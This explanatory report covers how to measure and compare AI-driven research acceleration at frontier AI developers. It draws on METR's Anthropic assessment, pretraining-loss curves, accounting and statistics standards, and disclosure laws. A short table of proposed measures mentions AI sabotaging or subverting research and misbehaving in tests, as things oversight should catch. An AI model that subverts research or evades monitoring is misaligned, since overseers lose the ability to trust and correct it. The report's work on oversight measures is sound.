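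The three internal models gained 10.5 points in at most four months, or at least 32 points a year. That is slightly faster than the 29 points a year on METR's chart, but three models are too few to show that progress is still accelerating. Even a public ECI score can be uncertain by several points, as with Gemini 3 Pro, for which Epoch AI's interval runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

If Google DeepMind's trend consists only of released models, the comparison with Anthropic is unfair to Google DeepMind, which presumably also has internal models better than its public ones. A fair comparison would include both companies' internal models or leave both out. Leaving them out would probably narrow the contrast but not remove it, since Anthropic's acceleration is visible in the public scores too.

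### Compute, or AI?

Google attributes Argon's above-trend score to compute and organization, while METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. The two companies' situations could really differ, or Google and METR could be classifying similar situations differently, since a company that buys more chips often uses some of them to run AI agents for its researchers.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. This fits a statement Anthropic later published, in which its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan credits better algorithms for most of the recent gains.

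But Kaplan also says that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need huge amounts of compute. If Anthropic tripled the compute for its experiments, its researchers could find better algorithms sooner even without more help from AI. Separating the effect of extra compute from AI's contribution requires data on experiments, staff and agents together.

METR had much of that data at Anthropic. A fair comparison would require the same accounting for Google. For each firm, researchers could estimate how much progress would have sped up if training compute, experiment compute and headcount had grown as they did but AI tools had stayed at their 2024 level. Subtracting that estimate from the actual speedup would give a rough measure of AI's contribution.

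### An outside assessor against a company's own report

METR spent weeks inside Anthropic and chose its own analysis, though Anthropic could redact what METR published. Google judged its own progress. A company may set a high bar for finding acceleration if that finding could trigger obligations, as it can under Anthropic's safety policy.

METR doesn't seem to have set out to find this result. Mowshowitz reports that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. That is compatible with METR's 1.9, but someone who saw only Anthropic's estimate would probably have assumed a smaller speedup. An outside assessor at DeepMind might similarly find a larger speedup than Google did, or might confirm Google's conclusion.

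Because the data are noisy, DeepMind could also have sped up by a third without its index clearly showing it. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic runs from about 20 percent below its estimate to nearly 50 percent above it. If DeepMind's data are equally noisy and the best estimate is no acceleration, the true pace could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.5 times the old one. The upper end of that range is about the same as the lower end of METR's interval.

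The missing outside assessment is the easiest of these explanations to address. If METR applied the procedure it used for Anthropic to DeepMind's models, with the same index, baseline and treatment of internal models, most of the other explanations would no longer apply or could be measured. For now, a real difference between the firms is plausible, but its size is unknown.

### Pretraining loss as a shared measure

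In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for comparing developers by a simpler measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, and consists of predicting a very large amount of text.

To measure loss, a developer tests the model on text kept out of its training data. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. The loss is 0.69 if p is always 50 percent and 0.22 if p is always 80 percent.

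Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, so the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

According to 机器之心, Pachocki supports using loss because it captures a broad range of abilities in one number, it doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. He also proposes using it in shared limits on development.

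OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

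Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and later to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's best internal model had a loss of 0.225 in November.

### Can two loss curves share an axis?

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 therefore doesn't mean that the model predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761.

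The units alone could account for a large gap. If tokens average four characters, a loss of 0.76 per token equals 0.19 per character. Tokens also differ between developers. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that the way a model splits text into tokens changes its loss even if its capacity is the same. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions.

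The results also depend on the test text. OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's code if they trained on similar code, and a curve based on code may differ in shape from one based on novels. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's curve as evidence that pretraining still produces gains, but describes it specifically as a measure of next-token prediction on held-out code.

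OpenAI's sevenfold change doesn't necessarily mean that it accelerated much more than Anthropic. Its earlier pace was so slow partly because GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, as OpenAI was improving those models mainly in ways other than pretraining. When a company returns to pretraining, the ratio of its new pace to its old one can be very large without an equally large change in its overall progress. METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI scores of OpenAI's models.

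Anthropic's ratio depends on whether unreleased models are counted. From March 2023 to February 2025, its models' loss fell by about 0.018 a year. The loss of its released models later fell by 0.013 between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 at least five months later, which is at most about 0.031 a year, or 1.7 times the earlier pace. The loss of its internal models fell by the same amount between August and November, nearly three times the earlier pace. Both ratios are rough calculations from a few models, but they show how much including unreleased models for only one firm could change a comparison of two firms' curves.

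All text also has some unpredictability that no model can remove, such as an arbitrary name in a program, and this sets a floor on a model's loss. As the loss approaches this floor, further improvements reduce it by less. Two firms that use different test texts have different floors, so the same improvements could produce differently shaped loss curves.

A shared test could solve most of these problems. An outside organization could collect code, scientific papers and fiction that no developer has trained on, and have every developer calculate its models' loss on the same text. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens would remove the effect of models splitting text differently. The developers wouldn't have to hand over their models, though someone would need to check that they had run the test properly. The organization would have to replace the text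 regularly and link the versions, as with a task basket.

### What loss leaves out

Loss can't show any improvement that comes from reinforcement learning. The figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article include several models with the same loss and very different AECI scores:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
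| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on AECI. Someone tracking only loss would have concluded that OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3. Loss is an imperfect guide even among models without much reinforcement learning. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) note that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a practical task.

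Kaplan also worries that developers could easily make loss look worse than it should. They could change how training ends, add other training goals, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format, and the finished product might be just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a higher loss would do a developer little harm. To make a model look worse on a broad index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track it together with a capability index such as the ECI.

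Conversely, loss can improve for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. A larger model trained on more data usually has a lower loss, whether people or AI agents designed it. An assessor using loss as evidence of research acceleration would have to compare models trained with the same compute, or adjust for the difference. A METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests that much of the acceleration consists of getting more from the same compute. A curve of loss at constant compute would show that part directly.

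Loss doesn't yet help in comparing Anthropic with DeepMind. 机器之心 reports that some readers called on Google to publish its own loss curve after Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. If DeepMind's curve had also steepened in 2026, it would suggest that pretraining had improved in a way that didn't show up in Google's capability index. A steady curve would be weaker evidence that DeepMind had not sped up, because its reinforcement learning could still have done so.

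## What can research statistics and company reporting standards teach?

Governments have compared research spending across countries since the 1960s, and investors routinely compare companies' profits and greenhouse gas emissions. These comparisons required statisticians and accountants to agree on what to count, which units to use, and what to do when a method changes. Their rules could fix several mismatches between AI developers' figures, but they are much less useful for estimating how fast research would have gone without AI.

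### Five criteria for research

In 1962, statisticians working with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, met in the Italian town of Frascati and agreed on a common way to measure research and development. The OECD published the first Frascati Manual in 1963 and has revised it six times. Under the current edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), an activity counts as research and development only if it meets all five of these criteria:

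1. Novel: a company's project must aim at findings that are new to the company and not already in use in its industry.
2. Creative: it must pursue ideas that improve on existing knowledge, which rules out routine changes.
3. Uncertain: nobody can know the outcome, the cost or the time precisely at the start.
4. Systematic: someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
5. Transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use or repeat the result, even if the company keeps it secret from outsiders.

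Some of what AI developers call research would not count as research and development under the OECD's definition. For example, the definition excludes copying and reverse engineering, so it would not cover a team of agents that reconstructs a competitor's training method.

The OECD considers human input inherent to creativity, the second criterion, and so requires every project to have a contribution from a researcher. Taken literally, this requirement would remove fully automated projects from the statistics. Suppose AI leads 26 of a firm's 100 projects and then takes over ten of the 26 completely. If those ten no longer count as research, the AI-led share falls from 26 to 18 percent (16 of 90), although automation has increased. AI developers would therefore have to drop the requirement.

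When its criteria don't settle whether work counts as research, the OECD sometimes sets a rule by convention. The first three phases of a clinical trial can count as research, but the fourth, after the drug's approval, counts only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance. This rule is partly arbitrary, but it is the same for every drug company. AI developers could similarly agree to stop counting work on a model as research once they release the model, unless the work leads to a new method.

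### Software as a borderline case

Nearly 43 percent of the research and development that US businesses performed in 2021 was for software, according to the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025). Small differences in how companies count software work can therefore have large effects on reported R&D. If US companies left out a quarter of the software work they now include, their R&D total would fall by about 11 percent.

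Suppose an AI developer spends $1 million on a program that records the results of training runs. The program uses only standard methods, so it isn't research in its own right. The OECD recommends three questions for software like this:

1. Is the project it belongs to research? If the training runs test a new method that may not work, yes.
2. Does the project need the software? The researchers couldn't tell whether the method worked without recording the results, so it does.
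3. Is the software only for research? If the product team uses it for 40 percent of the time to monitor the service for customers, the developer should count only the research part, about $600,000.

If the developer had written the same program only to monitor its service for customers, none of the $1 million would count.

Software that is the goal of a project has to meet the five criteria itself. A more efficient algorithm based on a new technique qualifies, but a new feature built with known methods doesn't. British tax guidance, which the OECD discusses as a model, similarly counts tests if their results feed back into solving a technical problem, but not if they only confirm that the finished program works.

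Anthropic's 80 percent and DeepMind's 75 percent are shares of production code, which includes routine product features but not throwaway research scripts. A share of research code under the OECD's rules would include the scripts and exclude the routine features. It would be more informative about research, but somebody would have to separate the research code from the rest.

Some companies say they can't separate research and development from their other work. The OECD quotes Amazon, which refused to identify research and development in its financial reports because it researches, develops and maintains its products at the same time. Amazon argued that any dividing line would be "imprecise". A frontier developer could make the same argument, since one training run can both test an idea and produce the next product. The OECD also warns that people who fill in surveys often have little incentive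 to read the guidelines, so adding notes and examples isn't enough. It recommends that statistical offices talk to the companies regularly. Its guidance also covers machine learning projects.

### Units for people, agents and chips

For international comparisons, the OECD mainly uses full-time equivalents, which are the hours people spend on research divided by normal working hours. Someone who spends 40 percent of their time on research for half a year counts as 0.2. Nobody can count as more than one, and people below 0.1 should usually be left out of both this measure and the headcount.

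For headcounts, the OECD prefers the number of people on a given date. It warns that counting everyone who took part during the year can lead to double counting. Anthropic's twelve-month count of active contributors resembles this second method. Anthropic's count also includes people who made only one small fix, whom the OECD would leave out.

Full-time equivalents don't work for AI agents, because an agent has no normal working week. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would be about 1.0 if OpenAI counted an agent running around the clock as one worker instead of three. Developers would need to agree on a unit, and running hours would be the simplest.

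The OECD also separates research that a firm performs itself from research that it pays others to do. If firm A pays firm B $10 million for a project and both report it as their own, the national total is $10 million too high. A firm counts contractors who work on its projects under its management, though separately from employees. It doesn't count consultants who deliver research to order. By this rule, an AI developer would count a contractor who works on its research team checking a model's answers, but not the staff of a company that sells it a finished study.

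The rules for equipment are less helpful for comparing two firms. The OECD counts rent in the year a firm pays it, but counts the full price of equipment in the year of purchase and ignores depreciation. Over three years, a developer that rents chips for $2 billion a year reports $2 billion each year, while one that buys chips for $6 billion reports all of it in the first year. Such differences partly average out across a country, but between two AI developers they could be larger than any real difference in research spending.

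### Confidential answers, public totals

National statistical offices usually collect these figures by surveying companies, and many countries require companies to answer. The offices publish totals but keep each company's answers confidential. In 2021, for example, US businesses reported $634 billion of research and development. The OECD has also proposed common survey questions that countries can choose to use.

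Companies may answer more openly when competitors can't see their answers. But the OECD notes that confidentiality prevents experts from examining the reported data together, which makes errors harder to find.

There may be too few frontier developers for published totals to hide each one's figures well. If a statistical office published the total agent hours of two developers, each could subtract its own and learn the other's. With three, the second largest could still make a good guess about the largest if the third was small. Statistical offices often withhold a total when one or two companies account for most of it. An office could instead publish something less revealing, such as whether the typical developer's agent hours had more than doubled. The public would then learn about the industry's trend, but only the office could compare the developers.

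### Comparable doesn't mean uniform

The International Accounting Standards Board writes IFRS, the financial reporting rules that many countries require. Its Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting (2018) sets out the principles behind these rules and distinguishes comparability from uniformity. Comparable accounts should show real differences between things as well as similarities.

Identical forms can fail the second half of that test. Suppose every developer had to report the share of its merged code that AI wrote. Firm A merges the code for its experiments, while firm B keeps that code in private folders. If both report 80 percent, they look alike, even though A's figure covers research and B's mostly covers products. Asking for separate figures for product code and research code would show the difference.

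Yip and Young (2012), in *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Improve Information Comparability?*, tested whether common rules achieve both aims. They studied companies in 17 European countries before and after the European Union made IFRS mandatory for listed companies in 2005. One of their three measures was how similarly two companies' accounts translate economic events into reported numbers. They found that similar companies in different countries came to look more alike, but dissimilar companies did not. They also found some evidence that how much comparability improved depended on the companies' institutional environment, which includes how well a country enforces its rules.

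This is encouraging for mandatory reporting, but companies had already been measuring profit for a long time, and auditors had been checking it. Nobody has comparable experience measuring how much research AI leads.

### Emissions and restated base years

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development first published in 2001, divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits itself, for instance from its vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and from the use of its products.

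The emissions from a data center's electricity are in an AI developer's scope 2 if it runs the data center itself, but usually in its scope 3 if it rents the same capacity from a cloud company. The Protocol's corporate standard requires scopes 1 and 2 but makes scope 3 optional, so a developer could lower the emissions it has to report by moving to the cloud. AI developers could avoid a similar problem by separately reporting research done by their own agents, research done with AI services they buy, and research done by suppliers.

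Scope 3 figures rely heavily on estimates. The Protocol's separate 2011 standard for them is meant for tracking one company over time, not for comparing companies. Many AI figures are likewise better for tracking one developer than for comparing several.

The Protocol also keeps emissions figures comparable over time. A company chooses a base year and recalculates that year's emissions if buying or selling a business, changing its method or finding an error would alter them significantly. It doesn't recalculate them for growth in its existing operations.

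Suppose a developer merged 1,000 lines of code a day in both 2025 and 2026, and ordinary software generated 100 of them each time. AI wrote 600 of the lines in 2025 and 750 in 2026. In 2026, the developer also starts leaving out the automatically generated lines:

| Counting rule | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in both years | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Without generated lines in both years | 67% | 83% | 17 points |
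| All lines in 2025, without generated lines in 2026 | 60% | 83% | 23 points |

Without recalculation, the developer would report a rise of 23 points, though several of those points would come from the new rule. Recalculating requires the old data, so developers would have to keep detailed records as well as the published percentage. A developer should also recalculate if it buys a startup whose staff already used AI heavily, adding the startup's past code to its own base year.

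Companies can also report intensity ratios, such as emissions per ton of steel or per dollar of revenue. If the price of steel doubles, emissions per dollar fall by half even if the furnaces are no cleaner. The Protocol requires companies to report total emissions and makes the ratios optional. An AI developer that publishes code per contributor could likewise publish the total amount of code and the number of contributors, so that readers could use a different denominator.

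### Industry metrics and outside checks

The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) wrote separate standards for 77 industries, because the issues that matter to a brewery differ from those that matter to a bank. Each standard has a short list of metrics, plus measures of the company's size to use as denominators. For software companies, one of these size measures is data processing capacity.

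The IFRS Foundation took over the SASB standards in 2022, and its International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued two standards of its own in 2023. Under the general standard, companies must consider the SASB metrics when they decide what to report, but they can conclude that a metric doesn't apply to them. The climate standard requires emissions figures for all three scopes, generally measured under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Both standards are binding only where a government or regulator adopts them.

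A list for frontier developers could be equally short, but it would have to apply only to the part of the company that does AI research. Otherwise, Google's figures would include its search and phone businesses as well as DeepMind.

Outside assurance is a check that a reported figure follows its stated method. Accountants offer two levels. In a limited review, they report that they found no sign of a significant error. For reasonable assurance, they do more testing and conclude that the figure is correct in all important respects. Neither level makes figures produced by different methods comparable, so an accountant could confirm both Anthropic's 80 percent and DeepMind's 75 percent without showing which company's share was higher.

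### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Several agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labor practices. They calculated each agency's score for each company in each category, then estimated how much weight the agency gave the category. This let them split the disagreement into three parts:

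| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only one of two agencies covers a category | 38% |
| Measurement | Both cover it but score it differently | 56% |
| Weight | Both cover it but give it different importance | 6% |

The exact split depends on the method. With an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little.

The agencies even disagreed on simple facts. Two of them recorded whether a company's chief executive also chaired its board, and the correlation between their answers was only 0.59. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, and this tendency explained about 15 percent of the variation in category scores. An AI judge could similarly grade a whole project too high because of a few impressive agent sessions.

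More disclosure doesn't necessarily make companies easier to compare. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that ESG rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, perhaps because there was more to interpret.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ratings because that would lock in an imperfect measure and discourage research into better ones. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2025), Berg supports standardizing what companies disclose but warns against regulating how others interpret it. Under this approach, AI developers would all publish the same basic counts, and outsiders could use them to estimate research acceleration in different ways.

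Berg also points out that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. Credit ratings can be checked against whether borrowers default. Research acceleration is somewhere in between, since it is much more clearly defined than good ESG performance but nobody can observe it.

### Splitting the gap between two acceleration figures

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, while Google's index showed a steady pace for its own models. Differences between the indexes behind these findings could be split into the same three parts. Scope would cover benchmarks that are in only one index, and weight would cover how much each benchmark counts. Measurement would cover differences on a shared benchmark, for instance if one company tests its models with better tools.

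However, Berg and colleagues could separate the three sources only because all six agencies had rated the same companies. Anthropic and Google measured different models, so part of the gap may be a real difference between the companies. Someone would first have to score one company's models on both indexes. Suppose they did, and found these increases in pace, with each benchmark group's weight in brackets:

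| | Coding | Mathematics | Images | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index X | 2.2 (75%) | 1.8 (25%) | Not covered | 2.1 |
| Index Y | 1.8 (50%) | 1.4 (25%) | 1.0 (25%) | 1.5 |

We can split the 0.6 gap between the indices into three parts. Dropping images from index Y raises its average to 1.67, so scope accounts for about 0.17. Giving coding and mathematics the same weights as in index X raises it to 1.70, so weight accounts for 0.03. The remaining 0.4 comes from measurement, because index X shows a larger increase on the same two subjects. Taking the steps in a different order would change the split slightly. Agreeing on how to run the tests would close two thirds of the gap here, far more than agreeing on weights would.

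Weights may matter more for other AI figures than for ESG ratings. They make little difference when a company's scores are similar in every category, but the share of work that AI leads can vary much more. In the earlier example, AI led 50 percent of engineering but only 5 percent of research judgment, and different weights alone made one firm's figure twice the other's.

### Counting what happened

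The rules on boundaries, units, restatement and confidential collection would carry over well to code shares, agent hours and computing power use, because firms can keep records of these and outsiders can check them. Research statistics and company accounts mostly measure things that can be recorded and checked, such as money spent, hours worked and fuel burned.

Research acceleration also depends on what would have happened without AI. Emissions accounting has a similar problem when a company claims that a project prevented emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has a separate standard for such projects, which requires the company to estimate a baseline scenario, meaning what would have happened without the project. These estimates can be far off. West and colleagues (2023) examined 26 forest projects that sold carbon credits, using similar areas without projects to estimate how much forest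 would have disappeared anyway. Most of the projects hadn't significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it much less than claimed.

AI developers have fewer good comparison groups, because every frontier developer uses AI. Suppose a developer's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as in 2024. If progress without AI would have stayed at its 2024 pace, AI has made research 1.9 times as fast. If progress would have slowed to 0.8 times that pace because good ideas are getting harder to find, the speedup is about 2.4 times. If extra computing power would have raised progress to 1.3 times that pace, the speedup is about 1.5 times. A reporting standard could require the developer to state and justify its assumption about progress without AI, but an auditor could check only the 1.9 figure against the company's records.

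## What would a common report contain, and who could require it?

Researchers have proposed several lists of what AI developers should report about the automation of their research. The lists overlap a good deal, but they mostly leave each developer to define the measures. California, New York and the European Union have laws on frontier AI, but none requires a standard measure of research acceleration. Outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to publish and on the few assessors developers give access to.

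### Fourteen measures

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures and rate how sensitive each one is for the developer that discloses it:

| Type | Measure | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on tests of research tasks | Low |
| Experiments | How AI, people and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Share of staged sabotage by AI that the company's oversight catches | Low to moderate |
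| Experiments | AI's tendency to misbehave in tests | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Low |
| Surveys | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | High |
| Operational records | How researchers divide their time | Low to moderate |
| Operational records | Defects in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it | Moderate to high |
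| Operational records | Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Moderate to high |
| Organizational data | Number of researchers and their performance | Moderate to high |
| Organizational data | Distribution of compute | High |
| Organizational data | Compute's share of research spending | Moderate |
| Organizational data | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high |

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is the most direct measure of the pace of progress. If a benchmark score takes half as much compute to reach this year as it did last year, efficiency has doubled. This ratio has no units to convert, but two developers would still have to use the same benchmarks and run them in the same way. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the gain is due to AI.

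Several of the other measures are about human control. To learn about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, a developer would survey staff whenever it launched a training run or released a model, asking whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The developer could add these questions to its existing approval process.

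Measures of human control can be as hard to compare as measures of speed. Two developers might both report that people reviewed 90 percent of AI-written code changes, but Chan and colleagues point out that one company's "review" could be a quick glance and another's a detailed audit.

One proposal gives companies, governments and third parties different tasks. Companies would track how far automation has gone, how it affects oversight, and whether it helps safety research as much as capabilities research. Third parties, such as nonprofit research organizations, would estimate headcount and compute from public sources. They would also write survey questions and build time-tracking software for companies, which would make developers easier to compare if several adopted the same ones.

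Governments would set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Chan and colleagues recommend starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. These four include the only two measures they rate as highly sensitive, so companies are unlikely to publish those two voluntarily.

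Industry totals would show the overall trend but could hide a developer that was far ahead. Suppose three developers of equal size each use 10 percent of their compute to run AI for their own staff. The industry's share would rise to 20 percent whether one developer alone raised its share to 40 percent or all three doubled theirs. The government could use the individual filings to tell these cases apart, but the public couldn't.

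Chan and colleagues also warn that automation and acceleration may not rise together. AI could take over nearly every research task while progress still depended on people for one of them, such as setting the overall direction. If AI then took over that task too, progress might speed up dramatically while the measures hardly changed. A common report should therefore list the tasks that people still lead, as well as giving a percentage.

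### CSET's indicators and Anthropic's methods

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe also produced a list of fourteen indicators, covering AI's broad capabilities, its scores on research benchmarks, and signs of automation inside companies. Toner and colleagues marked the indicators that seemed especially feasible to collect and those that seemed especially valuable. Two of the seven signs from inside companies got both marks: researchers' own impressions, and measures of research progress such as the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss.

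They marked the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff delegate to AI as valuable, but not as especially feasible, to measure. One measure they suggest is the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. Another indicator is the ratio of compute used for experiments designed mainly by people to compute used for those designed mainly by AI. This could show how much a company trusts AI's research judgment.

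The gap between a developer's best internal model and its best public one got only the feasibility mark, but it would be unusually easy to compare. Each developer could report the dates when staff began using a model and when customers could. For an unreleased model, it could report the number of days since staff began using it.

At least four of the workshop's indicators also appear in some form on Chan and colleagues' list: research spending, staffing, compute efficiency and researchers' opinions. These would be a reasonable core for a common report. In 2026, METR also published a proposal on keeping the public better informed about the wider subject of the risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

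In September 2026, Anthropic chose to measure how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Wheatley reports that Anthropic published its methods for other developers to use. But Google's main figures the following month were still code shares and its own capability index.

A developer's disclosure can prompt a competitor to follow within weeks. In the clearest case, OpenAI published its loss curve in November, and Kaplan then released Anthropic's, writing that he was "responding in kind". The two curves weren't directly comparable, however.

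### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" (quoted in Chan et al.). Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Because the summary is about risk, a developer could comply without stating how much of its research AI does.

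The law holds each developer to its own framework, and the frameworks have different thresholds. As Chan and colleagues describe them, Anthropic's threshold is fitting two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Because OpenAI's threshold is about added labor rather than the pace of progress, a developer could pass it while remaining far below Anthropic's if a shortage of chips kept the extra labor from speeding up research much.

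SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Anthropic's chief architect wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. If he counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law does, the duty to assess internal use may not apply to most of those models. Better algorithms would widen this gap in coverage, because developers could build more capable models below the threshold.

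New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, it largely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, it mainly covers safety frameworks and incidents.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories report on their models to the EU's AI Office, but the public sees much less. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues concluded that the Code and SB 53 "do little to create transparency" about indicators of automated research. They also note that the AI Act may not cover models that a company uses internally outside the EU.

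A new law could require such indicators, but Toner and colleagues describe two drawbacks. First, a strict legal duty could give frontier developers' lawyers more say over what the developers share with agencies. Some workshop participants with government experience said that developers already share information with agencies informally. Second, the required indicators could become outdated. A legislature could reduce the second problem by requiring an annual report with certain fields and letting an agency choose and update the measures.

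The US government could also use powers it already has. Toner and colleagues mention the Defense Production Act as a possible way to make companies share information privately with the government. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports this and thinks Congress should see METR's full report, including what Anthropic redacted. A subpoena to one company would only produce that company's evidence at one point in time, so Congress would have to request the same figures from several developers to compare them.

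### Publication, confidential filing and resident assessors

When publication is voluntary, a developer chooses the measure, the date and the definition. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investment. The incentive may be the opposite in a confidential filing, since Chan and colleagues think companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A regulator with both the published and confidential figures could check whether a developer had told investors and the government the same thing, provided both figures used the same definition.

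Confidential filing also lets developers report totals that they would not publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information on compute and training as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly. But the company did publish the share of its research compute that went to safety. A common report could likewise include shares and growth rates in the public version and the underlying quantities in the government's version.

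Embedded assessors see more than a government filing is likely to contain. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It had committed to stronger outside assessment the month before. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

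The companies' rights over what assessors publish have varied:

| Engagement | What the assessor could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |
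| METR as resident assessor at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November 2026 | What each agreed scope allows | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The review in which METR had the weakest terms had the fewest redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. For the assessment of acceleration, METR had much more sensitive data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to how open a company is, because a company that shows assessors more also has more to redact.

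Redactions may be a particular problem for evidence about acceleration. In its joint pilot with four developers, METR noted few cases in which redacted information mattered to its conclusions, but data on how a company speeds up its research is more useful to competitors. However, Anthropic allowed METR to publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. An assessor could therefore publish comparable conclusions about several developers even if most of the evidence stayed private.

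METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could use the same procedure at both if its agreements with them allowed it. It would also need similar access at each company, because otherwise a difference in its conclusions could come from the evidence it was able to see. According to Lorica, METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models when it assessed acceleration there.

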